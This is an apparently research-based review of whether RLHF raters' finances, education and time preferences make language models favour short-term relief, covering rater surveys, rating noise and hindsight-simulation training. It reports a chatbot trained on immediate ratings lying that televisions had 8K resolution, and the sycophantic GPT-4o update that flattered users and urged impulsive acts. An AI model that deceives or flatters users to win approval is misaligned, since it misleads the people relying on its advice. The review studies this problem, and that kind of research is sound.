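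The evidence on mental capacity is more mixed. In 2013, Mullainathan, Shafir and two coauthors reported that Indian sugarcane farmers did worse on cognitive tests before harvest, when they were poor, than after it. One test shows a number such as 888 and asks how many digits it has, so people have to stop themselves from answering "eight". Carvalho and colleagues estimate that the farmers took 19% longer to respond before harvest. When 2,723 of the Americans took the same test, response times differed by less than 1% between those tested before payday and those tested after, even though people were more preoccupied with money before payday.

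Mani, Mullainathan and colleagues objected in their reply, *Scarcity and cognitive function around payday*, that about half of these people had two paydays in the month, so someone tested a week before one payday might also be a week past another. They reanalyzed the data and found that people who took the test no more than three days before payday scored 4.8% lower than people tested after it. They acknowledge that the result depends on which measures they use. People also chose when to take the test. Someone who took it two days before payday had usually left the invitation unanswered for several days, and may have been more distracted to begin with.

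Across the whole literature, financial scarcity does seem to be linked to lower cognitive performance. *The Impact of Financial Resources on Cognitive Performance* (Szecsi, Kolumban and colleagues, 2025) describes a meta-analysis of 256 effects from 29 datasets, most of them correlational, in which scarcity was associated with cognitive scores 0.29 to 0.58 standard deviations lower. Much of that gap reflects education, so it is weak evidence of how running short of money would affect a given person.

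For a shortage of money to change time preference in this way, the lost attention that lowers test scores must also make people more short-sighted. A recent experiment in rural China found that it didn't. Zhu, You and colleagues (2026), in *Scarcity, cognition, and health decision-making*, asked 479 adults in two provinces to imagine having to find either ¥20,000 or ¥1,000 within a week. The larger sum was about 70% of average annual household income in the Yunnan sample and 180% in the poorer Shaanxi sample.

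In Yunnan, people who imagined the larger expense got 55% of the reasoning puzzles right, compared with 62% for those who imagined the smaller one. Yet they were no more present-biased. Among people who made consistent choices about money, 48% showed present bias after imagining the larger expense and 55% after imagining the smaller one, not a significant difference. In Shaanxi, imagining the larger expense worried people but changed neither their reasoning nor their time preference. The choices were hypothetical in both groups.

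An attention effect would be more worrying than a liquidity effect, because it would affect ratings even when the advice is for someone else. A long answer about debt takes effort to read, and it may not mention the benefits that would come next year until the fourth paragraph. But distraction would probably cause many kinds of rating errors, which mostly add noise. It would make a model short-sighted only if distracted raters missed later consequences more often than immediate ones. That is the tunneling hypothesis, which has the weakest support.

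### When being short makes people plan ahead

A shortage of money can also lead people to choose to receive money later. Dykstra (2024), in *Patience Across Payday*, ran an experiment with 1,229 Mechanical Turk workers whose main income came monthly from another source. Each had a 1% chance of winning $50, and chose whether the prize would come on a payday at least a month away or three weeks after that payday. Waiting earned them nothing extra, so the main reason to wait was to avoid spending the money too early.

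The share of people who took the later date was 34.5% among those who chose on the day after payday and about 12 percentage points higher among those who chose eight days before payday. People were also most likely to say they were low on cash eight days before payday (68%, compared with 57% just after payday). Dykstra had predicted that people would be more willing to commit before payday, reasoning that being short now reminds people that they will be short again.

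The result needs some caution because it depends on one comparison out of four, although that one remained significant after a correction for multiple tests. People who chose two, five or eleven days before payday did not differ reliably from those who chose the day after. Choosing the later date also isn't quite the same as patience. Someone who expects to run out of money in the fourth week of the month is asking for cash when they will need it most, so their choice still reflects liquidity, along with some foresight.

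Other field evidence is also mixed. Dykstra cites a study by Fehr, Fink and Jack in which Zambian farmers were less prone to overvalue their possessions when they were short of money before harvest, apparently because they paid closer attention to the decision. But Kaur and colleagues found Indian factory workers were more productive when they had more cash. A shortage might therefore make some raters slower or sloppier while making them more sympathetic to an answer about budgeting. We can't assume raters who are short of money will prefer the answer that offers relief now.

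### Whether poverty changes people's taste for good

Payday experiments can't settle whether years of poverty make people care less about the future, because all the participants knew the shortage would end within days. Carvalho and colleagues say the effect of a permanent change in income is still an open question.

In a longer test during the pandemic, Blain, Globig and Sharot (2025), in *Adapting temporal preference to scarcity*, surveyed 1,145 Americans in late March 2020, as markets fell and unemployment rose. People who reported a larger blow to their income discounted future rewards more steeply, even after the researchers controlled for age, gender, education and usual income. The effect was small (standardized coefficient of 0.12). Among 184 of the same people whom the researchers analyzed again in June, patience tended to have fallen in those whose income shock had grown and risen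 in those whose shock had eased.

Patience that changes with income over ten weeks does not look like a permanent taste. But the study can't show which route caused the change, because every question offered a choice between money sooner and money later, and people who had just lost income needed cash. Blain and colleagues also did not choose who lost income, so something else that changed that spring, such as illness at home, could have affected both income and patience.

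In *The Psychology of Poverty*, Haushofer and Salicath (2023) judge the evidence on how scarcity and stress affect economic preferences "relatively weak". Zhu and colleagues cite a 2026 review of 67 studies of time preference in rural areas, which concluded that much of the apparent variation came from how researchers define and measure time preference rather than from scarcity itself. A convincing test would follow people for years after a lasting rise in income and ask them about choices between now and later involving work or health as well as money, so that a need for cash could not explain the answers.

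If such a lasting preference exists, it could well affect the ratings, since someone who gives little weight to next year in their own life may also give it little weight in a stranger's. It would also be hard for a company to remove. Paying raters weekly instead of monthly might ease their cash shortages during the month, but would probably do nothing about a preference acquired over twenty years. The company would have to change whom it hires, or tell its raters how much weight to give the user's future.

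## Who rates the answers and what they earn

Raters are far more likely than the general population to have a degree, and many are short of money or unsure whether they will have work next month. Educated people tend to be more patient, while people in insecure circumstances tend to be less so. Even if the second premise of the argument is true, and feedback comes from people in unusual circumstances, we therefore can't infer from it whether a model would favor patience or impatience. Outsiders mostly don't know who the raters are for the models people use today.

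### The raters behind named datasets

OpenAI recruited the InstructGPT raters through the freelancing site Upwork and Scale AI, which supplies data workers. Of the roughly 40 raters, 19 answered an anonymous survey by Ouyang and colleagues. About three-quarters of the respondents were under 35, and all but two had a degree. Filipinos and Bangladeshis each made up 22% of respondents, and Americans 17%.

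OpenAI's researchers screened candidates for the job by checking how often they ranked answers and flagged sensitive texts as the researchers did, with a soft cutoff of 75% agreement on each. They also graded candidates' own replies to delicate prompts. Tests like these favor people who judge answers the way the researchers do. If the researchers tended to prefer advice with later benefits, a candidate who kept preferring quick relief would have been less likely to be hired, regardless of their own finances. The effect was probably tiny, since under 4% of the prompts in one of OpenAI's test sets asked for any advice.

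For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), Anthropic invited American workers on Mechanical Turk who held the site's "Master" qualification. About 20 of them supplied roughly 80% of the data. The researchers kept the workers who wrote well and largely let them decide what counted as helpful. The workers agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time, so they had more room to express their own views than OpenAI's raters did.

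A pool this small can be unusual by chance. The average patience of 20 randomly chosen people would typically differ from the population's average by about 0.22 standard deviations (1/√20), which is more than half the typical gap between two countries.

Researchers have since built much larger pools of raters. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries through Prolific, a site where people take part in studies for pay. They offered £9 an hour for a task that took about 70 minutes, which was too little work for anyone to live on. About half of the participants lived in the US or the UK, half were under 35, and 59% had a degree. All of them spoke English. Kirk and colleagues gave them no guidelines on what makes a good answer, because they wanted to record how people disagree.

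Meta's Community Alignment dataset contains over 233,000 comparisons made by 3,603 people in the US, India, Brazil, Italy and France, according to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025). They earned between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on their country and education. All of them went through training, and the researchers used attention tests and audited the raters' written explanations.

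The researchers also picked out subsets of raters that roughly match each country's population in age, gender and ethnicity, but not in education. About 77% of the American raters had finished some form of post-secondary education, both in the full group and in the balanced subset. A pool can therefore look representative and still be very unusual in education, the trait most reliably associated with patience.

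Information about raters' finances is much harder to find. One exception is *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), which gives household incomes for the raters of Sparrow, an early DeepMind chatbot, all of whom lived in the UK. Even income data is of limited use, because assets seem to predict patience better. A table of raters' savings and debts would be more informative, but no developer seems to have published one.

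### Two surveys of American data workers

Surveys of data workers in general contain more information about pay, but they also cover content moderators and people who check search results, so they describe chatbot raters only approximately.

The bleaker of two recent American surveys is AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, the work of a union for Alphabet workers and an advocacy group. They surveyed 160 people between April and July 2025. The median respondent earned $15 an hour and had 29 paid hours a week, which comes to $22,620 a year. A quarter relied on public assistance, mainly food aid and Medicaid, and 22% had at some point been homeless because they couldn't afford housing. The headline figure is that 86% worried about meeting their financial responsibilities. (The breakdown is 63% often and 26% sometimes, which adds up to 89%, so one of those numbers must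 be wrong.)

About two-thirds of respondents also spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and only 30% received any pay for such time. Someone who works 29 paid hours and waits three unpaid ones earns $435 for 32 hours, or about $13.60 an hour. With eight unpaid hours of waiting, the rate falls to about $11.75.

Tasks often come with a time limit. Of the 69% of respondents who had to meet target times, more than half said the targets often gave them too little time to do the task accurately. A former worker on Outlier, a platform that Scale AI owns, described getting five minutes to read an essay-length text, grade it and write feedback. On some projects, a task expired if it ran past its maximum time, and the worker earned nothing for it.

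Scale AI's *The Economic Impact of the Data Annotation Industry* (2025) gives a much more favorable account. In October 2025, the consultancy Oxford Economics surveyed 914 Americans who work through Outlier. Of these, 84% had at least a bachelor's degree, twice the share in the US workforce, and 41% had a postgraduate degree. More than half worked under 20 hours a week on the platform. Almost half saved some of their earnings, and 19% invested some.

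Each survey produced results that suit its sponsor, partly because of how the researchers recruited respondents. AWU-CWA and TechEquity tested their questionnaire on union members, then shared it through social media and worker networks, where people with complaints are more likely to see it and respond. Oxford Economics emailed a random sample of Outlier workers, which is a better method, but the consultancy gives no response rate, and workers who had already left in frustration probably didn't reply. Scale AI paid for that study and advised on the questions. The published results explain in great detail why workers value flexible hours but leave out their hourly earnings.

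The respondents also worked for different companies. Telus and GlobalLogic, which supply raters to Google, were among the largest employers in AWU-CWA and TechEquity's sample. One Telus worker said the company paid $12 to $14 an hour. Outlier may well pay more.

The two groups have more in common than the headlines suggest. In the union's survey, 55% of respondents had at least one other job, and in Scale AI's, 50% had a job or a business outside the platform. Most Outlier workers (87%) spent some of their earnings on living costs, and 16% said they would draw down savings and 13% would take on debt if the work stopped. The workforce probably includes both teachers who rate answers in the evening to build up savings and full-time raters who can't afford a car. A company could get mostly one kind or the other, depending on which vendor it hires.

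### Late pay in Egypt, Kenya and Latin America

Data workers in poorer countries are also well educated, and their income is even less secure. Raymond, Neveux and colleagues (2025) surveyed several hundred people who do small tasks on online platforms for *Data Work in Egypt*. About three-quarters were men, a similar share were between 18 and 34, and at least 70% had a bachelor's degree. They earned $1.22 an hour on average, slightly more than the average Egyptian wage. But they averaged only about 12 hours a week on the platforms, so they earned $59 a month from this work, compared with a monthly minimum wage of $147. Three in four still depended on this money to pay their bills.

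The money also arrived irregularly. When Raymond and colleagues compared people's earnings over three months, the largest group had extremely volatile incomes. One worker said a vendor held each payment for 39 days before sending it to PayPal, and the money then didn't reach the worker's card until the start of the next month. Another 120 people had used unofficial middlemen in the United Arab Emirates to get their money out. Some of the tasks in this survey were liking posts or subscribing to channels, so we can't tell how many of these people rate chatbots.

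In Kenya, a survey by a pay-research group and a workers' association found similar insecurity. WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026) reports 57 responses from data workers, most of them graduates, with an average age of about 27. They had earned around $200 from their main platform or employer in the previous month, and nine in ten were worried about their future. The survey took place just after Meta ended a contract with the Nairobi company Sama and more than 1,000 people lost their jobs. It would probably have found less worry at a calmer time and among people outside a workers' association.

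Mushro (2025), in *From Double to Triple Burden*, surveyed 30 data workers in Latin America, half of whom said they were paid only sometimes or infrequently. That share could easily be far off, because the sample was small and respondents passed the survey on to one another. Mushro is also affiliated with Sapien AI, a company that sells this kind of work.

Late or missing pay may affect ratings more than low pay does, since it can make raters doubt advice that relies on someone else's promise. American raters have this problem too. In AWU-CWA and TechEquity's survey, 31% had been suspended, usually without pay, and one worker described a colleague who lost access to almost $1,000 in his account for two years. As far as we know, nobody has tested whether such experiences change how people rate advice.

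### Specialists and AI judges

Some developers now look for raters with particular expertise and pay them much more. Even the lowest rate for Community Alignment, $28 an hour, is almost twice the median in the union's survey. But people hired for their expertise do not always live in rich countries. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a dataset for testing models that operate computers, used a vendor that looked for people with at least a bachelor's degree, many of them engineers. Of these workers, 56% were in India and 24% in Nigeria. The shares for all five countries are multiples of 4%, so there may have been as few as 25 workers.

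Higher pay could remove some of the insecurity that makes people look impatient, but it may not reach the raters who matter most here, those who judge answers about loans and diets. Questions on these subjects are not technical, so a company is likely to give them to generalists. Generalists still seem to do much of the work. On Outlier, 52% of respondents worked mainly on language, creative writing or general projects, compared with 15% on biology, mathematics or coding. Expertise doesn't guarantee better pay. A worker with a PhD told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that a company had recruited biologists as experts and then given them the same tasks as everyone else.

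Other developers have replaced some raters with models. Community Alignment did this in an experiment with PRISM. It kept the prompts that Kirk and colleagues' participants had written, but used a judge based on GPT-4o to choose as preferred whichever answer better fitted a given value, such as tradition. On a hand-labeled test set, the judge matched the human labels 86% of the time for one pair of opposing values and 78% for another. The participants' own ratings did not influence the models the experiment produced.

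No major developer appears to have published how much of the feedback for its commercial models now comes from AI. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) write in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* that most developers still depend heavily on human feedback and disclose little about the process. Without that figure, we should treat human raters as one influence of unknown size.

### How raters compare with everyone else

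The pools with usable figures differ a lot in age but are all well educated.

| Pool | People who answered | Under 35 | With a degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT raters | 19 | 74% | 89% |
| Anthropic's early crowdworkers | 28 | 46% | 71% |
| PRISM participants | 1,500 | 50% | 59% |
| Community Alignment, US | 672 | 42% | 77% |
| Community Alignment, India | 1,192 | 74% | 82% |
| Outlier workers, US | 914 | 31% | 84% |
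| Egyptian platform workers | about 650 | 74% | at least 70% |

The figures for Anthropic come from a comparison by Kirk and colleagues, and those for Community Alignment include anyone who finished post-secondary education. For comparison, 42% of American workers have a bachelor's degree. Even the crowdworkers in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), who tried to get Anthropic's early models to behave badly, were twice as likely as other Americans to have graduated from college.

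Education should make raters slightly more patient than average. In the British data, people three steps higher on the education scale were about 0.35 standard deviations more patient. The average Outlier worker is roughly one step above the average American worker. If education and patience are related in the same way in the US, Outlier's raters would be about 0.12 standard deviations more patient than American workers overall. If half of American workers would choose a smaller sum now over a larger one later, about 45% of Outlier's raters would.

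Income insecurity could cancel out graduates' greater patience. In the pandemic survey by Blain and colleagues, people whose income had taken a blow one standard deviation larger than average were about 0.12 standard deviations less patient. A pool of graduates who had all recently had such a blow might therefore be about as patient as everyone else. This is only an illustration, since nobody has measured either effect in raters. The effect of education on patience may also carry over to ratings more than the effect of a cash shortage.

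The youth of many raters is a poor reason to expect impatience. The youngest pools in the table are mostly in poorer countries, where young people tend to be more patient than their elders. Outlier's American workers are only a little younger than the US workforce, with 65% under about 45, compared with 57% of the workforce.

Nationality may distinguish one pool of raters from another more than education does, since most raters have degrees wherever they live. A typical gap in patience between two countries (0.37 standard deviations) is also about three times as large as the effect of education at Outlier. A company that switched from American graduates to graduates in a less patient country could change its pool's average more than by hiring Americans without degrees. However, graduates who find work with foreign companies may be unusually patient for their country, so the true gap between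 the pools could be much smaller.

Raters ultimately need to be compared with the people who use the model, who aren't typical of the public either. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale cite research in which younger and better-educated people were more positive about AI and trusted it more. If such people also use chatbots more, raters resemble users more closely than they resemble the public, and their education would be less of a problem than the table suggests. Many raters would still differ from users in having insecure pay, so the second premise is stronger for insecurity than for age or education.

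### What developers disclose

The most detailed descriptions of raters in commercial projects date from 2022, and developers have since become more secretive. In *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, Silva reports that Amazon, Google and Meta refused in 2025 to say which annotation services they used to develop their models. Silva's employer, SOMO, a Dutch research group that investigates large companies, used public sources to identify at least 30 intermediaries that supply data workers to those three companies, Microsoft or Nvidia. Amazon alone appeared to use 18, and the true numbers are probably higher.

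This makes it hard to say anything firm about the pool behind a current model. One vendor might employ graduates who want extra savings, while another employs people who wait for tasks at $14 an hour, and a developer can use both. Pools can also change quickly. In 2023, American raters working on Google's AI through the vendor Appen won a raise from $10 to $14.50 an hour. A year later, as Silva recounts, Google ended the contract and said it would move the work to new suppliers. Even a careful survey of Appen's raters would have revealed little about who rated Google's models after that.

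Vendors could fill this gap cheaply. The questionnaire for Outlier's workers took about ten minutes and already included a question about how they spent their earnings. Adding a few choices between money now and money later, along with a question about savings, would show whether those raters are more or less patient than other Americans. Having the same people rate two answers to the payday question would be even more useful, because it would also show whether their patience affects the advice they prefer.

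## What a rating expresses

A rater's own time preference can affect a model only if the rater compares answers that treat the future differently and judges them by personal taste. Most comparisons involve no trade-off over time, and some developers tell raters to set their own taste aside. The argument's third premise, that feedback expresses the rater's time preference, is therefore weak for most feedback and untested for the part where it could matter. A likelier cause of short-sighted models is that people rate answers before anyone knows how the advice turned out, so even patient raters can reward answers that merely sound good.

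### Which rating tasks involve time

Rating tasks differ greatly in how much room they leave for a time preference.

| What the rater compares | Trade-off over time | What patience could change |
|---|---|---|
| Two proofs of the same theorem | None | Nothing |
| A formal and a friendly version of an email | Hardly any | Very little |
| Two answers about a debt, quitting a job or a diet | Direct, over weeks to decades | Whether relief now beats a benefit to the same person later |
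| Two answers about climate policy | Across generations | How much people not yet born count against people alive today |

A user who hates their job might ask whether to resign tonight. One answer congratulates them on their courage, and the other suggests finding a new job first. An impatient rater could easily prefer the first answer and a patient rater the second. A rater's discount rate, k, is most likely to matter for personal questions like this one, since it is a poor measure of the weight they give to future generations.

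Nobody seems to have counted how much feedback concerns personal trade-offs over time or the interests of future generations. The closest figure for a commercial project comes from InstructGPT, where under 4% of the prompts in one test set asked for any advice. If the ranking data had the same mix, fewer than about 1,300 of its 33,000 prompts asked for advice, or 33 on average for each of the 40 raters. Some of those would have involved no delay, while a few prompts of other kinds, such as requests for a business plan, would have involved a long one.

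Figures on what users ask are no better for this purpose. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers 182 chatbot conversations that eight people had over two weeks. Homework made up 69% of them and shopping 9.6%, while conversations about relationships, careers and fitness were rarer. But the study's software looked for only nine topics, not including personal finance. The share of questions about such personal matters has probably grown since InstructGPT. OpenAI said in 2025 that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy*.

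The problem would matter even if only a small share of comparisons involved time preferences. A reward model learns almost nothing about payday loans from thousands of comparisons between proofs, so those comparisons do little to offset a leaning in the few that concern debt. If anything, a leaning is more likely to arise by chance when only a handful of raters have judged such questions.

### Whose judgment the rater is giving

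Whether a rater's own patience belongs in the data depends on the role the developer wants the rater to play. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles: extension, evidence and authority.

In the extension role, raters apply the designers' preferences to cases the designers have no time to judge. A rater who would take the payday loan but knows the designers favor budgeting should rank the budgeting answer first. If the rater follows their own preference instead, the designers can overrule them.

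Raters in the evidence role might report on a fact, such as whether a loan costs almost 400% a year, or on a community's standards, such as whether most people would consider a piece of advice reckless. They are not reporting their own wishes. A rater's own time preference should not affect a judgment of fact. It should affect a judgment of community standards only if the developer has recruited a representative sample and treats each rater as one member of it.

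When raters have authority, their preferences count because of who they are. Coyne compares such a pool of raters to a "mini-legislature", chosen at random from the public, whose decisions bind the developer to some extent even if it disagrees. In this case, the developer wants to collect the raters' own time preferences.

Coyne classes InstructGPT as extension. The classification is easy because Ouyang and colleagues wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences", meaning those of the researchers. Their guidelines, rulings on edge cases and screening of candidates all discouraged raters from following personal taste. The instructions probably did more than the screening, which could pass candidates who disagreed with the researchers about trade-offs over time. For example, a candidate might agree with the researchers on 80% of ordinary comparisons but on none that involve such a trade-off.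 If those comparisons make up 4% of the test, the candidate's overall agreement is 0.96 × 80%, or about 77%, which is above the 75% cutoff.

Experiments show that instructions can strongly shape ratings. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues taught people the scoring rules of a simple delivery game, in which a vehicle gains and loses points on its way to a goal, and asked them to compare pairs of short routes. They trained some people to count the points earned along each route, and others to judge how far each route fell short of the best possible play, which depends on where the vehicle ends up. Both groups largely followed their training, even though the scoring rules were the same for everyone.

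One group in effect looked at the past and the other at the future, so training alone changed how far-sighted people's ratings were. Rewording the question had a weaker effect, which was statistically significant only when the new wording encouraged people to count points already earned. A result about toy vehicles may not apply directly to financial advice, but asking raters which answer is more helpful could well produce different rankings from asking which one leaves the user better off next year.

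Coyne puts Anthropic's early project in the evidence category, because its crowdworkers had more freedom to decide what counted as helpful. The researchers hoped the "wisdom of the crowd" would make up for less checking. A worker who thought help meant quick relief could favor responses that offered it. PRISM's participants probably had the most freedom, because they had no rating guidelines.

Personal taste can also affect ratings in an extension project when its instructions are vague. OpenAI told raters to make sure answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne points out that this leaves a rater unsure whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own views, so different raters may well do different things. The two payday answers, for example, could both be truthful, both are meant to help, and each avoids a harm that the other risks. The guidelines give the rater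 little help in choosing between them, so the choice rests largely on the rater's own idea of how to weigh this month against next year. Instructions therefore do the least to limit personal taste in comparisons that depend heavily on time preference.

Coyne recommends separating these judgments instead of collecting a single rating. Designers could decide tone, experts could check medication doses, and representative panels could settle political controversies. By the same logic, a developer could ask one group of raters whether an answer about a loan states the costs correctly, and decide separately how much weight it should give to the user's future.

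### Ratings with no settled view behind them

Sometimes a rating doesn't express anyone's preference. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions they have no opinion on, and they call such answers non-attitudes. People also construct preferences on the spot from whatever considerations stand out. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for both non-attitudes and constructed preferences in the kind of ratings used to train models.

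Ghafouri and colleagues found that one PRISM participant had rated the same exchange, "Hello" followed by a stock greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave the same neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model scores of 87 and 54. The researchers examined 44 cases in which someone's scores for identical content differed by at least 15 points. They classified 57% as non-attitudes, 32% as constructed preferences and only one case as a genuine view that had not yet settled. These percentages describe only inconsistent ratings. When the same person rated identical or nearly identical content twice, the two scores differed by at least 15 points in about 20% of pairs.

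Wording also affected people's ratings. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were, one person gave a score of 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and a score of 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. Across pairs of prompts with equivalent meanings, 17% of people's scores differed by more than 30 points.

Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent raters were also more lenient, so errors like these may not cancel out in a large pool as random errors mostly would. Removing the most inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

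The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores averaging 13.2 points higher than those of the less consistent half. The abstract describes this as how much filtering changed the average score, but removing one of two equal halves would change it by only about half as much. Part of the link between consistency and higher scores may be an artifact. Someone who scores everything between 90 and 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so harsh raters can look more reliable than they are.

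Nobody has run this test on ratings of advice about the future, but they could show a similar bias. A rater with no view on payday loans might choose the warmer or more confident answer. If the warmer answer usually offers immediate relief, the ratings will favour the present even if no rater is impatient. Tight time limits would make raters more likely to judge by tone. The bias could also favour the future, since a stern warning about debt can sound confident too.

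Ghafouri and colleagues also tried to predict which raters would be inconsistent. Demographic, ideological, psychological and behavioral traits explained almost none of the variation, so a company couldn't screen out these raters by their profiles, but it could repeat some questions. A rater who sees the same two answers twice and prefers the loan answer one week and the budget answer the next is not applying a stable time preference. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention can't fully explain the inconsistencies, because they persisted among people who passed attention checks. They have not yet tested whether removing inconsistent ratings produces a better model.

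### Choosing for someone else

Even a rater with a stable time preference may not apply it to a stranger. Albrecht, Volz and colleagues (2011), in *What is for me is not for you*, scanned people's brains while they chose between earlier and later rewards. Reward-related areas were more active when people could get an immediate reward themselves, but not when it would go to someone else. People also chose more patiently for others.

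*Decisions for Others Become Less Impulsive the Further Away They Are on the Family Tree* (Ziegler and Tunney, 2012) compared people's own choices with what they thought other people should do. People recommended more patient choices for others who were more distantly related to them. A user the rater will never meet is about as distant as possible.

If this carries over to rating, raters will be more patient when advising others than when choosing for themselves, and they will agree with one another more often. On discounting alone, the payday loan is worth taking for someone whose k is above about 0.011 per day, so a rater with a k of 0.02 would take it and a rater with a k of 0.01 would not. If each discounts a stranger's money half as steeply as their own, their values fall to 0.01 and 0.005, so both would advise against the loan and the difference in their patience would no longer affect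 the rating.

These experiments don't settle the premise because they mainly compare averages. People could be more patient for others on average while the least patient among them still give the least patient advice. To test that, researchers would need to measure the correlation between people's own choices and the answers they prefer when a stranger asks. A high correlation would support the premise even if everyone became more patient when advising.

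Raters who must infer what the user wants may also favor the loan because they assume that someone asking about a payday loan wants money tonight. Even a very patient rater could make this guess about the user's impatience.

A rating also depends on what the rater believes will happen next. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. The short road is better only if the car drives well. In the paper's experiment, priming people with different beliefs about an artificial agent's abilities significantly changed which behavior they preferred. A rater who doubts that the user will stick to a budget has a similar reason to prefer the loan, and that ranking would look impatient even though it came from pessimism about the plan.

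### Rating before the consequences arrive

Good ratings of advice require foresight as well as patience. In a simplified version of a formula from Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, a rater values an answer at

V = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

where each r stands for how well things go for the user in one period, and γ is the weight that the rater gives to each later period relative to the one before. The E means that the rater averages over what they expect to happen. An answer that offers quick relief can win because γ is low, so that later periods hardly count. It can also win because the rater expects things to turn out better than they will.

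Liang and colleagues argue that training makes the second problem worse. A model can raise its ratings by writing answers that make people too optimistic, and this works even on a rater who cares about next year as much as today (a γ of 1). They propose simulating what happens after the user takes the advice and showing this to the rater before collecting the rating, a method they call reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS).

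Liang and colleagues tested it on chatbots that recommend products, restaurants or courses. In the shopping version, a user looks for an item with some feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and can choose one of three options or none. The chatbot has data on which options have the feature, but the user has to ask. They collected 11,000 comparisons between pairs of interactions for each of the three settings. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, stood in for the human evaluator. In one condition it judged each interaction as soon as the conversation ended, and in the other it was first given the outcome of the purchase.

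As a chatbot was trained on immediate ratings, the simulated shoppers grew steadily more satisfied but worse off. In one example, it claimed that two of three televisions had 8K resolution, when none did. The chatbot trained with hindsight said that none of them had it.

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with one chatbot or the other. Participants rated the service after deciding whether to buy. Those who had bought something then learned whether it met their requirement, and everyone rated the service again.

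| Result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit to the shopper (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Shoppers who bought nothing scored 0 for benefit, and those who used the first chatbot averaged less than that. Yet they had rated their chatbot as highly as the other group rated theirs.

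Rating too early was enough to produce a chatbot that pleased people at first and then let them down. Impatience can't explain this result, because the outcome arrived within the same session, and at a k of 0.013 per day, a ten-minute delay reduces an outcome's value by less than 0.01%. The training feedback also didn't come from human raters, so nobody's savings or payday could have affected it.

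However, the chatbot mostly did this by lying about products, and anyone with the specifications could have caught the lies immediately. An answer about a payday loan can be truthful and still short-sighted. The experiment shows that early ratings can cause harm even when no one is impatient, but not how often they do so in ordinary advice.

A study by Gebreegziabher and colleagues offers a little evidence from ordinary use. Its eight participants rated 71 answers when they first read them and again about 44 hours later. They changed their trust rating 40 times, 32 of them downward. One participant had relied on ChatGPT when confidently telling colleagues about a workplace policy, then learned that the policy had been repealed. The fall in trust was barely significant (p = 0.045), and trust was the only one of the five reported qualities to change significantly, so the result could be due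 to chance. But the participants' explanations fit poor foresight better than impatience. Many revised their ratings because they had tried the advice or checked it.

Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, argue that people judge an unfinished piece of reasoning by imagining how it will end. But common training methods treat the rating as a reward that the answer has already earned. On this view, a rating of an answer about a loan includes the rater's forecast of the user's finances, and training includes no way to check whether that forecast was right.

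### Alignment myopia and the GPT-4o rollback

Two papers from 2026 apply the same concern to AI models in general. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "alignment myopia" for training that focuses on what people prefer in the moment and neglects what happens to them later. It reviews possible harms to people's thinking, relationships, emotions and sense of control over their lives. A chatbot that solves a student's problem set gets a good rating, but the student may learn less. An AI companion that never disagrees may relieve loneliness at first but make real friends seem tiresome a year later.

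Much of this evidence concerns the effects of using AI, and Denton and colleagues say that training is one of several causes. They also warn that simply measuring over a longer period may not help. Social media companies moved from counting clicks to measuring whether people kept coming back, which can reward addictive products.

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position* why the problem is hard to fix with better ratings of single answers. They describe a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" may be the most comforting answer every time, and it isn't wrong any one time. But repeating it for weeks can keep the user from facing the truth. By the time they do, nobody can easily tell which of the many answers was to blame, which researchers call a credit-assignment problem.

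Anderson and colleagues consider immediate ratings reasonable for coding, summaries and looking things up, where a person can judge the result right away. For life advice, they want companies to offer an optional mode trained for long-term well-being and to ask willing users, days or weeks later, how things went. They accept that these follow-ups would be noisy and raise privacy concerns. Neither paper tests whether raters are impatient, and the mechanism both describe would work just as well with patient raters.

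In the best-known case of a company training too hard on immediate approval, the approval came from ChatGPT's users rather than paid raters. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

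OpenAI had added a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. As quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the company said the changes weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Some testers had thought the model seemed slightly off, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, but OpenAI released it after users responded well in trials. OpenAI said "we focused too much on short-term feedback", as quoted in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

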